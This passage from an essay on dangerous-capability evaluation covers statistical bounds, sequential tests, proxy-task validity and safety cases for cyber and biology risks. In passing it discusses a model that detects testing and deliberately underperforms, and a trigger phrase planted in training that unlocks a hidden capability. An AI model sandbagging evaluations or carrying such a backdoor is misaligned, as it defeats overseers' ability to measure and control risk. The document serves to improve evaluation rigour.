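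Attempts can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the cost of one long run on a simulated network at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but at $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model anyone can download. A thousand DeepSeek runs would cost about $1,200. But against a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and an intruder with a 1% success rate is much less of a worry with only three tries. A developer who reports a bound should say which of these situations the claim covers.

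For very rare events, we learn little even from large clean samples. Kaur measures this by how far a clean record should shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean trials double the odds in favour of the lower one, and 458 multiply them by ten. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean trials, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, multiply the odds by only about 1.3. Assuming that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, Kaur calculates that a clean record can't double the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

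Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites found them adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This does not show that tests for weapons capabilities are useless. The true rates of those capabilities are disputed and mostly unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that any particular one is that rare.

Kaur finds that, at a rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. The comparison is between rates of 1% and 0.5%, at which one would expect about five and about three harmful outputs in 520 trials. Zero and one are both below these numbers, so both results favour the lower rate. The finding is easy to misuse, because it does not show that a developer can outweigh a demonstrated failure with a clean record from elsewhere. Kaur treats whether a system can produce an output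 at all as a separate question, on which a reproduced success is strong evidence and a clean record is very little.

### When 100 attempts are fewer than 100 trials

The 2.95% bound depends on treating M's 100 attempts as independent trials, but M made five attempts at each of 20 tasks. If the claim is only about M's average success rate on these tasks, the bound still holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as repeated attempts at the same task are independent.

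The developer, however, made a claim about tasks of this kind in general. If M either always solves a given task or never does, then after one failure the other four attempts at that task add no information. The sample then consists of 20 tasks, and M might still solve up to 13.9% of the tasks in the wider class.

The right bound probably lies between these extremes. A standard approximation in survey statistics treats 100 attempts, with five per task, as equivalent to 100/(1 + 4r) independent attempts, where r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If r is 0.5, M's record is equivalent to about 33 independent attempts and the bound is 8.6%. The developer can't estimate r from M's results, because every outcome was the same, and would have to use easier tasks on which M succeeds only sometimes.

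An attacker who can choose the target will also care more about the task that suits M best than about M's average. M made only five attempts at each task, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of 45%. Similarly, the red-teaming result comes from only four people, so the share of equally skilled red-teamers who could get M to break into a network in the same time could be as high as 53%.

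Real test suites have the same structure. In the July comparison, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, only eight of which were at its expert level. If a model failed all 40 attempts at the expert tasks, the upper bound on its success rate would be 7.2% counting each attempt separately, but 31% counting each task once.

Tasks may also depend on each other. The developer of Model M used the same prompt format throughout, so a defect in the format could have spoiled all 100 attempts. Kaur describes a more extreme case, in which a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a policy of underperforming on every task. Because every result then depends on that one choice, the number of independent trials would be closer to 1 than to 20 or 100, and further trials of the same sort would add very little evidence.

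### Tests that could establish absence

Most statistical tests start by assuming there is no effect and check whether the data contradict that assumption. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse this approach for claims of incapability. The tester picks a safety threshold and starts by assuming that the system's success rate is at or above it. The developer may claim that the rate is below the threshold only if the data would be improbable under that assumption, conventionally with a probability below 5%.

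By this standard, Model M's tests could not have shown a rate below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the model would still have a 37% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. Zero successes was the strongest evidence the test could have produced, so it could not have supported the claim even if the claim was true. The probability that a test will establish a true claim is its power, and a test with too little power is underpowered.

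Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An underpowered report may still be correct, but it gives little reason to believe its conclusion. If the evaluators never state a threshold, critics have to infer one, and whether they judge a report underpowered depends heavily on that inference, because the same data might be adequate for a threshold of 10% and far from adequate for one of 0.1%.

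If the developer plans to run 299 trials, a single success prevents it from claiming that M's success rate is below 1%. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, there would be a 26% chance of at least one success. If the developer instead fixed the number of trials at 628, it could allow up to two successes and still claim a rate below 1%. It could then make that claim 97% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%.

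The developer should not restart the count after a success, because anyone who keeps restarting will eventually record 299 failures in a row, even if the true success rate is well above 1%. Sequential testing lets a tester check the results after every trial without this problem. In Wald's version, from the 1940s, the tester chooses two rates, say 1% and 0.1%, and keeps a running score of how much more likely the results are under one rate than the other. Each failure moves the score a little towards the lower rate, and each success moves it a long way back. Testing stops once the score reaches a limit in either direction.

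If the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, 326 failures in a row are enough to accept the lower rate, and one success cancels the evidence from about 254 failures. When the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes roughly 400 trials on average, compared with 628 for the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

These numbers depend heavily on the lower rate. If the developer of Model M had chosen 0.5% instead of 0.1%, it would have needed 585 failures in a row instead of 326. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on automated driving, criticises a method of choosing this rate as arbitrary despite the rate's large effect on the amount of testing. The developer should therefore commit to both rates before testing begins.

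Developers also test for many capabilities at once. Suppose a system's true success rate is exactly 1% for each of ten capabilities, and the developer tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one capability below the threshold is 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to 528 for each. The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the results by strength and allows a larger error for each one further down the ranking.

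*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), on experiments that measure how much AI systems help people do harm, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. This warning and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's seemingly opposite advice both make sense, because they start from opposite assumptions. An experiment of this kind usually starts by assuming that the AI system gives no help, so a stricter test makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume at the start that the capability is present, and a stricter test then makes it harder to conclude that the capability is absent.

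In such experiments, it is often a hasty generalisation too to conclude from "no significant difference" that the model has no effect. Suppose two of 20 volunteers complete a task without a model and six of another 20 complete it with one. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), though the success rate has tripled and the data are compatible with an increase of 40 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. To claim that a model makes no important difference, researchers should use an equivalence test to show that the effect lies within limits they fixed in advance.

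### From the tested tasks to a family of tasks

The calculations so far hold for tasks drawn at random from the class that the claim covers. Nobody has a list of all the ways to break into a small company's network, so developers use the tasks they have, which tend to be short and easy to score. AISI's July results show how such a selection can mislead. On its short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but on a long simulated attack it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. Anyone who had generalised from the short tasks would have overrated it, and nothing guarantees that such errors will always be on the side of caution. (Whether either kind of task measures the ability that matters is a separate question.)

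In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a limited number of tests can support a claim about tasks outside the test set. They define a capability as a property of a model's results over a family of tasks, such as its error rate in each of several environments or in the worst of them. By this definition, a benchmark score is only evidence about the capability.

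If the family is a single environment and the tester draws tasks from it at random, the tester can estimate the average error rate without knowing anything about how the model works. But Wu and colleagues prove that with m unrelated environments, a tester who wants to estimate every error rate to within ε may need a number of tests proportional to m/ε². They imagine a model whose error rate in each environment is slightly above or slightly below one half, as if decided by a separate coin toss. Results from one environment then give no information about the others, and the tester needs about 1/ε² tests in each environment to tell the two possibilities apart.

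For 50 kinds of network and a margin of five percentage points, m/ε² is 20,000. Asking only about the kind of network that the system handles best doesn't help, since it might be any of the 50. That is often the relevant question for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will look for that kind of network.

The figure of 20,000 trials is too high for a system that fails everywhere. Rates near one half are the hardest to estimate, whereas 59 trials without a success are enough to show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 5%. Doing this separately for 50 kinds of network takes 2,950 such trials, or 6,750 with a Bonferroni correction. The number of trials still grows with the number of kinds of network. If the kinds are unrelated, a developer who has tested three of the 50 knows nothing about the other 47.

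Real environments usually overlap, which can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Company networks, for instance, combine many of the same programs and mistakes in different proportions. The tester can draw tasks from one common pool and, for each environment, give more weight to the tasks that are more common there than in the pool. Wu and colleagues measure overlap by how well the best such pool fits the environment it fits worst. Their measure is the χ²-radius, V, which is smaller when the environments overlap more. The number of tests needed is then at most of order (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the accepted chance of error.

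Suppose that each environment contains half of the task types in the pool, all equally common. V is then at most 1. If δ is 5%, going from 50 to 500 environments raises this limit by only a third. If the environments have nothing in common, 1 + V equals m and there is no saving, so the same increase would require ten times as much testing.

This method requires the tester to know the whole family of tasks in advance. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume this and leave other cases for later work. The assumption is a large one for computer intrusion, where an attacker may use a technique nobody has thought to list. Anyone arguing from overlap should therefore state which environments the tester considered and why others would resemble them.

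### Capabilities that work like rules

Some claims are about every case rather than the average. "The model always adds correctly" is false if it gets a single sum wrong, and "the model cannot write a working exploit" is false if a single prompt gets it to write one. Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for such claims. They consider functions, computable by a small Boolean circuit, that take a string of n bits and return 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The tester has to estimate the total number of errors by trying any inputs and seeing the outputs, without looking inside the circuit.

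The proof compares a function that never makes an error with one that makes errors only on a single block of consecutive inputs in an unknown place. A very simple circuit can produce such a block, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. If the block contains 1,001 of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs, a tester could try more than 270 million inputs and still have at least a 75% chance of missing it. If the tester misses it, the results are the same for both functions, so no analysis of them could distinguish the two.

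The same reasoning applies to a claim of incapability if 1 marks a dangerous success instead of an error. A system that fails at a task on almost every input might succeed whenever the prompt contains a particular phrase, and random testing would be very unlikely to find that phrase. This hardly matters if users also choose their prompts at random, because they would almost never find the phrase either, but it matters a great deal if somebody knows the phrase, for example because they planted it during training.

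The result is a worst-case theorem. For any testing method with too few trials, there is some function in the class on which the method does badly. This does not show that real models contain such hidden exceptions. Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for neural networks, but they have not proved it. They also give an example where a few random tests are enough. A parity function checks whether an odd number of certain bits are 1, and any parity function that makes errors makes them on exactly half of all inputs. The chance that ten random tests would all miss the errors is therefore less than one in a thousand.

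Whether test results generalise therefore depends on how a model's abilities are related. If every system that could break into one of 50 similar networks could also break into many of the others, failures on a few would be good evidence about the rest. The developer of Model M could look for such a pattern in the results of comparable systems. It could also examine M's training or internal workings, which the testers in the theorem can't do.

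### Results that expire

A claim about future models generalises from a sample that contains none of them. The sample is again unrepresentative, this time because the tested models are older than the models the claim covers. A developer makes this mistake by citing last year's tests in this year's safety case, and a government makes it by concluding from tests of current models that AI will not be able to do something.

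"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated corporate network, with about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16.

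A tester in March could have truthfully reported that Opus 4.6 never finished the attack. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so even a claim about Opus 4.6 alone needed some caution. A claim that AI systems could not finish the attack would have been wrong within weeks.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. On its own, the increase from three to six is weak evidence of progress, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much by chance more than a third of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are no more exact. The news site The Decoder reported 2 successes in 10 from AISI's first tests, while AISI's May post gave 3 in 10.

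The stronger sign of change came from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", built around industrial control technology. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had cautioned that the April failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

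A test result is evidence about the checkpoint that was tested, and one product name can cover several checkpoints. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. If a developer writes only "we tested Mythos Preview" in a safety case, readers can't tell which version was tested. The developer should identify the tested version and give reasons for applying the result to any other version.

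In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically what happens when capabilities grow faster than the tests. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect and use the highest level detected to estimate how dangerous a system is. This estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit. But once a system moves into a range that no test covers, the shortfall grows as fast as the capability does. The model is theoretical and uses a single scale of danger, so it can't be used to predict when a particular test result will become out of date.

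A developer could try to calculate from past progress how long its test results will remain valid. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over a year, task length increases 2.8 times at the first rate and almost six times at the second. A developer who had relied on the November estimate would have had much too small a margin within a few months. AISI says that its fitted curve is not a prediction, and that its estimates for the longest tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

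Claims about what attackers outside the big laboratories can do also go out of date, but later. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest downloadable model in its cybersecurity tests, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had. Across its tests, AISI estimated that downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI had not tried hard to get the best performance from the downloadable models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

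By September, stronger models had reached or come close to the maximum score on another set of tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that Astra averaged a 100% success rate on Irregular's network attack simulations, up from 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These simulations are shorter than The Last Ones, so the scores are not comparable. Irregular adds that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular properly limits this negative finding to what it observed, without claiming that Astra or its successors cannot carry out such attacks.

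Partial results can show that a claim of inability is close to becoming false. Opus 4.6 completed no attacks on The Last Ones, so a count of completed attacks would have scored it the same as models that barely got started, but a count of steps showed that it was already getting halfway. AISI says that confidence in inability arguments should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

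## Putting a proxy task in place of the dangerous capability

Even a perfect sample of test tasks would not by itself show that Model M cannot break into a real company, because none of the tasks is a real intrusion. Proxy substitution is the fallacy of drawing that conclusion from the test results without arguing that they carry over to real intrusions.

Adding more tasks of the same kind can fix a poor sample, but not the problem of testing a proxy. Many cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of characters called the flag. If the developer of Model M ran every such challenge in existence, it would know exactly how good M is at capture-the-flag without generalising from a sample, but it could still be wrong about what M would do in a company's network. To reach a conclusion about that, the developer needs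 a premise about how the challenges relate to a real intrusion, or a test that is closer to one.

### The necessity condition

The inference is valid if we add the premise that whoever can do the target task can also do the proxy. Since M cannot do the proxy, it then follows that M cannot do the target. We can call this premise the necessity condition, because it makes success at the proxy necessary for success at the target. An eyesight test for drivers meets the condition fairly well, because safe driving requires seeing at least well enough to read a number plate across the street.

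If a proxy is sufficient but not necessary for the dangerous capability, as discovering new software flaws is, an evaluator can infer danger from a pass. That makes the proxy useful for early warning, but failing it doesn't show that the system lacks the capability. Failing a proxy that is harder than the target doesn't show this either, because a system with the dangerous capability may not manage it.

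A proxy task can correlate fairly well with a dangerous capability even though many systems with that capability fail it. Imagine 100 AI systems, of which 20 can break into a small company's network. Of those 20, 12 pass the proxy task and 8 fail it, while only 2 of the other 80 pass. The correlation between passing and being able to break in is 0.66, yet 40% of the dangerous systems fail the proxy. Someone who learns only that a system failed should lower the probability that it is dangerous from 20% to about 9%, which is not much reassurance.

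The important number here is 40%, the share of capable systems that fail the proxy. Evaluators can rarely measure this share, because they would need a set of AI systems they already know to be dangerous. They can, however, give the proxy to human specialists who do the real work. If many of the specialists fail, then passing the proxy is not necessary for doing that work, at least for people.

Most tests produce a score, so the condition has to include a threshold that anyone who can do the target would reach. A low threshold makes the premise easier to defend, because a capable intruder is more certain to score at least 10% than at least 60%. But the developer can then conclude that M lacks the capability only if M scores below that low threshold.

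### A necessary step and an avoidable one

Suppose the developer wants to know whether M can carry out a multi-stage intrusion, which requires moving from one machine to another. The developer puts M on a machine inside a test network, gives it a working password for a second machine, and asks it to log in there and read a file. If M keeps failing with working tools and varied prompts, the developer has a good argument that M cannot carry out the intrusion by itself.

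Even this argument assumes that M itself must perform the necessary step. The claim about M excludes expert help but not help from a lay user, who could type in the password while M does the rest. The developer would therefore also have to test whether M can tell a lay user what to type.

In a second proxy, M receives a program with a known memory error and has to write code that takes control of the program. This task is harder, and closer to what people imagine as "hacking". But M could fail every such task and still be able to break into a computer system, because an intruder can download an attack that somebody else has written or trick an employee into handing over a password.

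The developer can repair this argument by also testing the other routes. If M fails at every route and the list of routes is complete, M cannot get in. The argument then depends mostly on whether the list is complete.

The first proxy has a different drawback, because a capable model will probably pass it. Developers can be more confident that the dangerous task requires a proxy if the proxy is easy, but fewer models will fail an easy one. They have to find a task that is hard enough for the model to fail and that the attack is certain to require.

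*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a "bottleneck assessment". Experts name an ability that attackers need but currently lack, such as laboratory skill, and evaluators test whether the model supplies it. The report concedes that experts may specify the wrong bottleneck. For example, a model that fails at thinking up new biological threats may still help with weapons in ways that nobody tested. An attacker may also combine two models, one with good ideas and one that is good at carrying them out, to get past bottlenecks that neither model could overcome alone.

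### From risk model to evaluation in a cyber safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, outlines an inability argument about cyberattacks for an imaginary AI system. It contains no test results, but it states most of the premises that developers usually leave unsaid.

| Link | Premise that carries it | Proposed support |
|---|---|---|
| From acceptable cyber risk to risk models | The developer has identified the easiest ways to cause serious harm, and a system that cannot enable these is unlikely to enable others | Risk analysis by recognised outside bodies, or outside review of the developer's own |
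| From risk model to proxy tasks | A system that fails the tasks poses no concern under this risk model | Resemblance to the necessary steps of the attack; expert judgement; experiments |
| From proxy tasks to thresholds | The scores distinguish levels of usefulness to real attackers | Scores of people with different levels of skill |
| From thresholds to evaluation results | The testers brought out as much ability as the attacker could | Records of the testing, independent review, further training of the system |

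Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. They don't argue that the system is incapable of novel attacks, because evaluators may be unable to foresee which ones to test. Instead, the developer has to monitor for new kinds of attack after release and be ready to take the system offline. The proxy tasks therefore support only the part of the claim about conventional attacks.

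A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the system helps a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models because of another necessity condition: a system that can enable the hard attacks should also be able to enable the easy ones.

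That is plausible for people but less certain for AI systems. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four models on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges that its designers graded by how quickly human competitors had solved them. One of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, solved none of the medium challenges but 12.5% of the hard ones. The exception is small, since 12.5% was a single challenge, but Meta also remarks that the human labels do not always match what is difficult for models. A developer who picks the attacks that are easiest for humans may therefore miss the ones that are easiest for the model.

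For the example risk model, the proxy tasks are two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the real capability. But they consider the tasks adequate only if failure implies that the risk model is of no concern. This is the necessity condition, and the 100 imaginary systems show that correlation does not guarantee it.

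They prefer to support adequacy by showing that what the challenges require resembles the necessary steps of the attack. This is the right kind of support as long as the challenges require nothing else. If a challenge also includes a kind of cipher that no real attacker meets, a system capable of the attack can fail because of the cipher. They also accept challenges that strongly predict success at the essential tasks. For this, showing that systems which pass the challenges can usually do the tasks is not enough, because the argument requires that systems which can do the tasks usually pass the challenges.

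The wording is also unclear about whether the system has to fail one suite or both. Failing only one should not be enough to show that the system lacks the dangerous capability, because the risk model covers help with either finding flaws or exploiting them. A system that never finds a flaw could still help someone exploit a published one.

To set the threshold, the developer needs a baseline of how people at each skill level score on the tasks without AI. Goemans and colleagues warn that experiment participants may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. For a claim of inability, the dangerous mistake is to set the baseline too high. If the "apprentices" in the study were unusually good, for instance, a system could be as useful as a typical apprentice and still score below the threshold. Evaluators may also be tempted to choose tasks on which the system does badly, and the proposed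 remedy is to have outsiders validate the choice.

Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for two empirical premises. One is that the choice of tasks and the threshold are the only aspects of the proxy that matter. The other is that a score can understate ability only if the testers make a weak effort or the system deliberately underperforms. The paper marks both premises as assumptions, which at least allows a reviewer to challenge them.

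Meta gave a shorter argument for releasing its Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta's safety framework covers, among other risks, automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks. As a proxy for these, evaluators tested the model on ten practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box. They told the model which kinds of flaw were present and which steps to take, and whenever it failed a step, they gave it the correct result so it could try the next one. The model completed 41% of the steps on average but did not fully compromise any machine.

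The help makes this failure stronger evidence of inability, because a system that could break into a defended network unaided should be able to break into a practice machine with hints. An easier version of the dangerous task is often the best proxy for arguing that a system lacks the capability. However, the model had only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. Meta reports that extra time brought almost no further successes, but acknowledges that better tools might have revealed more ability.

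Meta based its conclusion on a comparison with three other open models, not on that failure. It argued that the new model scored about the same as or below them and so was unlikely to add much to existing risk. This argument assumes that if the new model were more dangerous than the others, it would also score higher on the proxy. The count of compromised machines can't support this assumption, because all four models scored zero. The share of completed steps is more useful, but one still has to argue that it ranks the models as a real attack would.

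### What written biology tests measure

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They say a test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting the benchmarks gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds from academic conferences, so the figures for dangerous-capability tests could be better or worse.

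A test can lack validity because it leaves out part of what matters or because it includes something irrelevant. A test that leaves something out is too easy, so a pass is less alarming, but a failure still supports the claim that the system lacks the capability. An irrelevant demand can make a capable system fail, so failure is weaker evidence for that claim. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a particular structured format, which can itself be difficult for models to produce. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

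Tests that supposedly measure the same thing should also agree, a property called convergent validity. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Nova Premier did better than Amazon's earlier Nova Pro on questions about cybersecurity but no better on capture-the-flag challenges. At least one of these tests must therefore measure something other than the ability to attack. A caption in the same report substitutes the proxy for the real thing by calling the challenges "real-world CTF attacks".

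Construct validity is harder to establish in biology because nobody can safely run the real task. *BioTIER* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation: knowledge benchmarks, which are often multiple-choice; benchmarks of applied research tasks; and studies of whether people do better with AI help. Developers rely heavily on the first two kinds because they are cheap and quick to repeat. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines the three benchmarks that developers most often reported.

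The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. Ho and Berg liken many of them to a science quiz and suggest this is because the benchmark's makers designed it largely to help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes the biology part as a test of factual knowledge and warns that models can use tricks to answer multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Such tricks raise scores, so they make models look more dangerous than they are and do not undermine an inference from a low score.

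One part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research tasks, tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. This is a problem for claims of incapability in particular, because a model that is bad at spotting planted errors could still be a good guide to the correct version.

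The Virology Capabilities Test, which they consider the most informative of the three, consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, many of them with images. It is so hard that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model that scores 20% has therefore not shown inability under the necessity condition, since people who can do laboratory work in virology score about the same. To draw any reassurance from the test, a developer would need a threshold below the scores of the weakest experts who can do the work, and few models would now fall below it. The best model had already scored 43.8% in June 2025.

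Some newer tests have the AI system carry out tasks instead of answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), one such test, acknowledges that a system can complete its tasks largely by writing code. A model that is weak at programming but gives excellent laboratory advice might therefore do badly. The paper also suggests that its human experts, biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience, could have scored higher with early feedback. A baseline that is too low makes models look more capable by comparison, so this weakness does not bias the test towards a finding of incapability.

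Most of what the written tests leave out is physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial with novices. It notes that written tests don't capture hands-on skill or show whether a beginner could get good advice from a model and act on it. Ho and Berg add that the tests also leave out access to equipment and premises, though they think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) states more generally that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for assessments with high ecological validity, meaning that the test conditions resemble those of the real task.

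These omissions limit what we can infer from a high score. A low score is reassuring only if a model needs the tested knowledge to be dangerous. A model that coaches a novice by text needs correct information, but it doesn't need to have memorised it. If the evaluators tested it without internet access and users will have that access, the model can look up what it didn't know. A low score on basic questions would be much better evidence of inability if the model had a search tool during the test.

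### When the scoring hides ability

A system can also succeed at the proxy task and get no credit for it. A well-documented example is the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects in which a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The same kind of error can also happen in an intrusion or biology test, but one can't use the benchmark's error rate to estimate how often.

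OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description, so that a correct solution could fail. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem didn't call for, such as a function named "get_annotation" that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One problem's description covered only one of the three bugs that its tests covered.

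The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and there may be more among those it didn't audit. But 59.4% is the relevant figure for anyone who cites failures as evidence. As models improve, they solve the fair problems and keep failing the flawed ones, so the remaining failures become weaker evidence of inability.

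OpenAI also found an error that raised scores instead of lowering them. Models had trained on some of the problems or solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled an unstated requirement from a project's release notes. These inflated results may not cancel out the unfair failures, because a model that can recall a public problem about a web framework won't have trained on a private test that its developer wrote last month.

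OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were also broken. Some tests were too strict, while others were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have similar weaknesses. In its biology evaluations, Meta found that two models, including its own, sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so it used another language model to extract the intended answers before scoring. Without that step, some correct answers would have been marked wrong. In the cybersecurity challenges, another model, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes described how to solve a problem but didn't carry out the steps. Meta thinks this may be a mild form of refusal,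 and it may partly explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges. A user who could carry out the steps would have got useful help from a run that scored zero.

Even a time limit can be an irrelevant demand. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that some programming tests had time limits suited to a fast language such as C++, which could make them impossible to pass in Python. The language model's developers compared running times to find these tasks. When several attempts agreed with each other but not with the official answer, they also took this as a sign that the official answer was wrong. Evaluators could check a dangerous-capability test in the same way before they report a failure.

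The necessity condition therefore has to cover the grader as well as the task. Any person or model that can do the target task must be able to get credit on the proxy. Developers can test this by having a specialist do the proxy task and submit the result to the same automatic grader. If the specialist's sound work scores zero, sound work by the model might also score zero.

### Reassured by failure, unmoved by success

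Lawrence Chan of METR says in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies have implicitly relied on low benchmark scores as evidence that their models are safe. High scores do not necessarily make a model dangerous, according to the article. Ho and Berg likewise consider poor results on biology tests a good sign and good results "highly ambiguous".

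This can look like a double standard. If a quiz is too unlike laboratory work for a high score to be alarming, it is not obvious why a low score should be reassuring. A developer that dismisses every high score because the test is unrealistic, but accepts every low score as proof of safety, will never conclude from testing that its model is dangerous.

If a proxy task tests something necessary but not sufficient for a dangerous capability, failing it shows that a model lacks the capability, but passing it doesn't show that the model has it. A driving examiner can consistently turn away people who can't read a number plate without licensing everyone who can, because driving takes more than good eyesight. Similarly, a model needs to know basic biology to guide someone through advanced work, but that knowledge may not be enough.

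A developer can dismiss a pass on a proxy test and still treat a failure as evidence of safety if the dangerous task requires the ability that the proxy tests. The developer's reason for dismissing the pass can show whether it does. If the reason is that the test left out defenders, equipment or manual skill, the test was easier than the real task, and a failure is still evidence that the system lacks the capability. But if the reason is that the test consisted of artificial puzzles that real attackers never face, a capable attacker might fail it too, so the developer can't use a failure on the same test as evidence of safety.

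Even with a sound proxy, a pass must raise the probability that M has the target capability if a failure would lower it. Suppose that probability starts at 10%, and that 95% of systems with the capability would pass the proxy, compared with 30% of systems without it. If M fails, the probability falls to about 0.8%. If M passes, it rises to 26%. In this example, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

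If a model passes a proxy task, the developer also loses any support that a failure would have given to the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Anthropic accepted this when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. It therefore applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Ho and Berg consider that decision largely justified, although they don't think the tests were strong evidence of danger.

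The other common response to a pass is to give the model a harder test. The Frontier Model Forum says that a model that gets past the known bottlenecks may then be tested in a simulation of the whole threat. If it proves ineffective there, the developer may still conclude that the risk is low. This is legitimate as long as the simulation is no harder than the real attack. But developers who keep raising the difficulty may end up with tests that many capable people would fail, like the virology questions on which experts average 22.1%. Once a model has passed the easier test, a low score on a test like that doesn't restore the argument that it lacks the dangerous capability.

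## Drawing conclusions from the absence of evidence

The developer of Model M has seen no sign that M can break into a company's network unaided. Whether this is a reason to believe M can't do it depends on how well the developer looked. Someone who argues from ignorance doesn't consider this.

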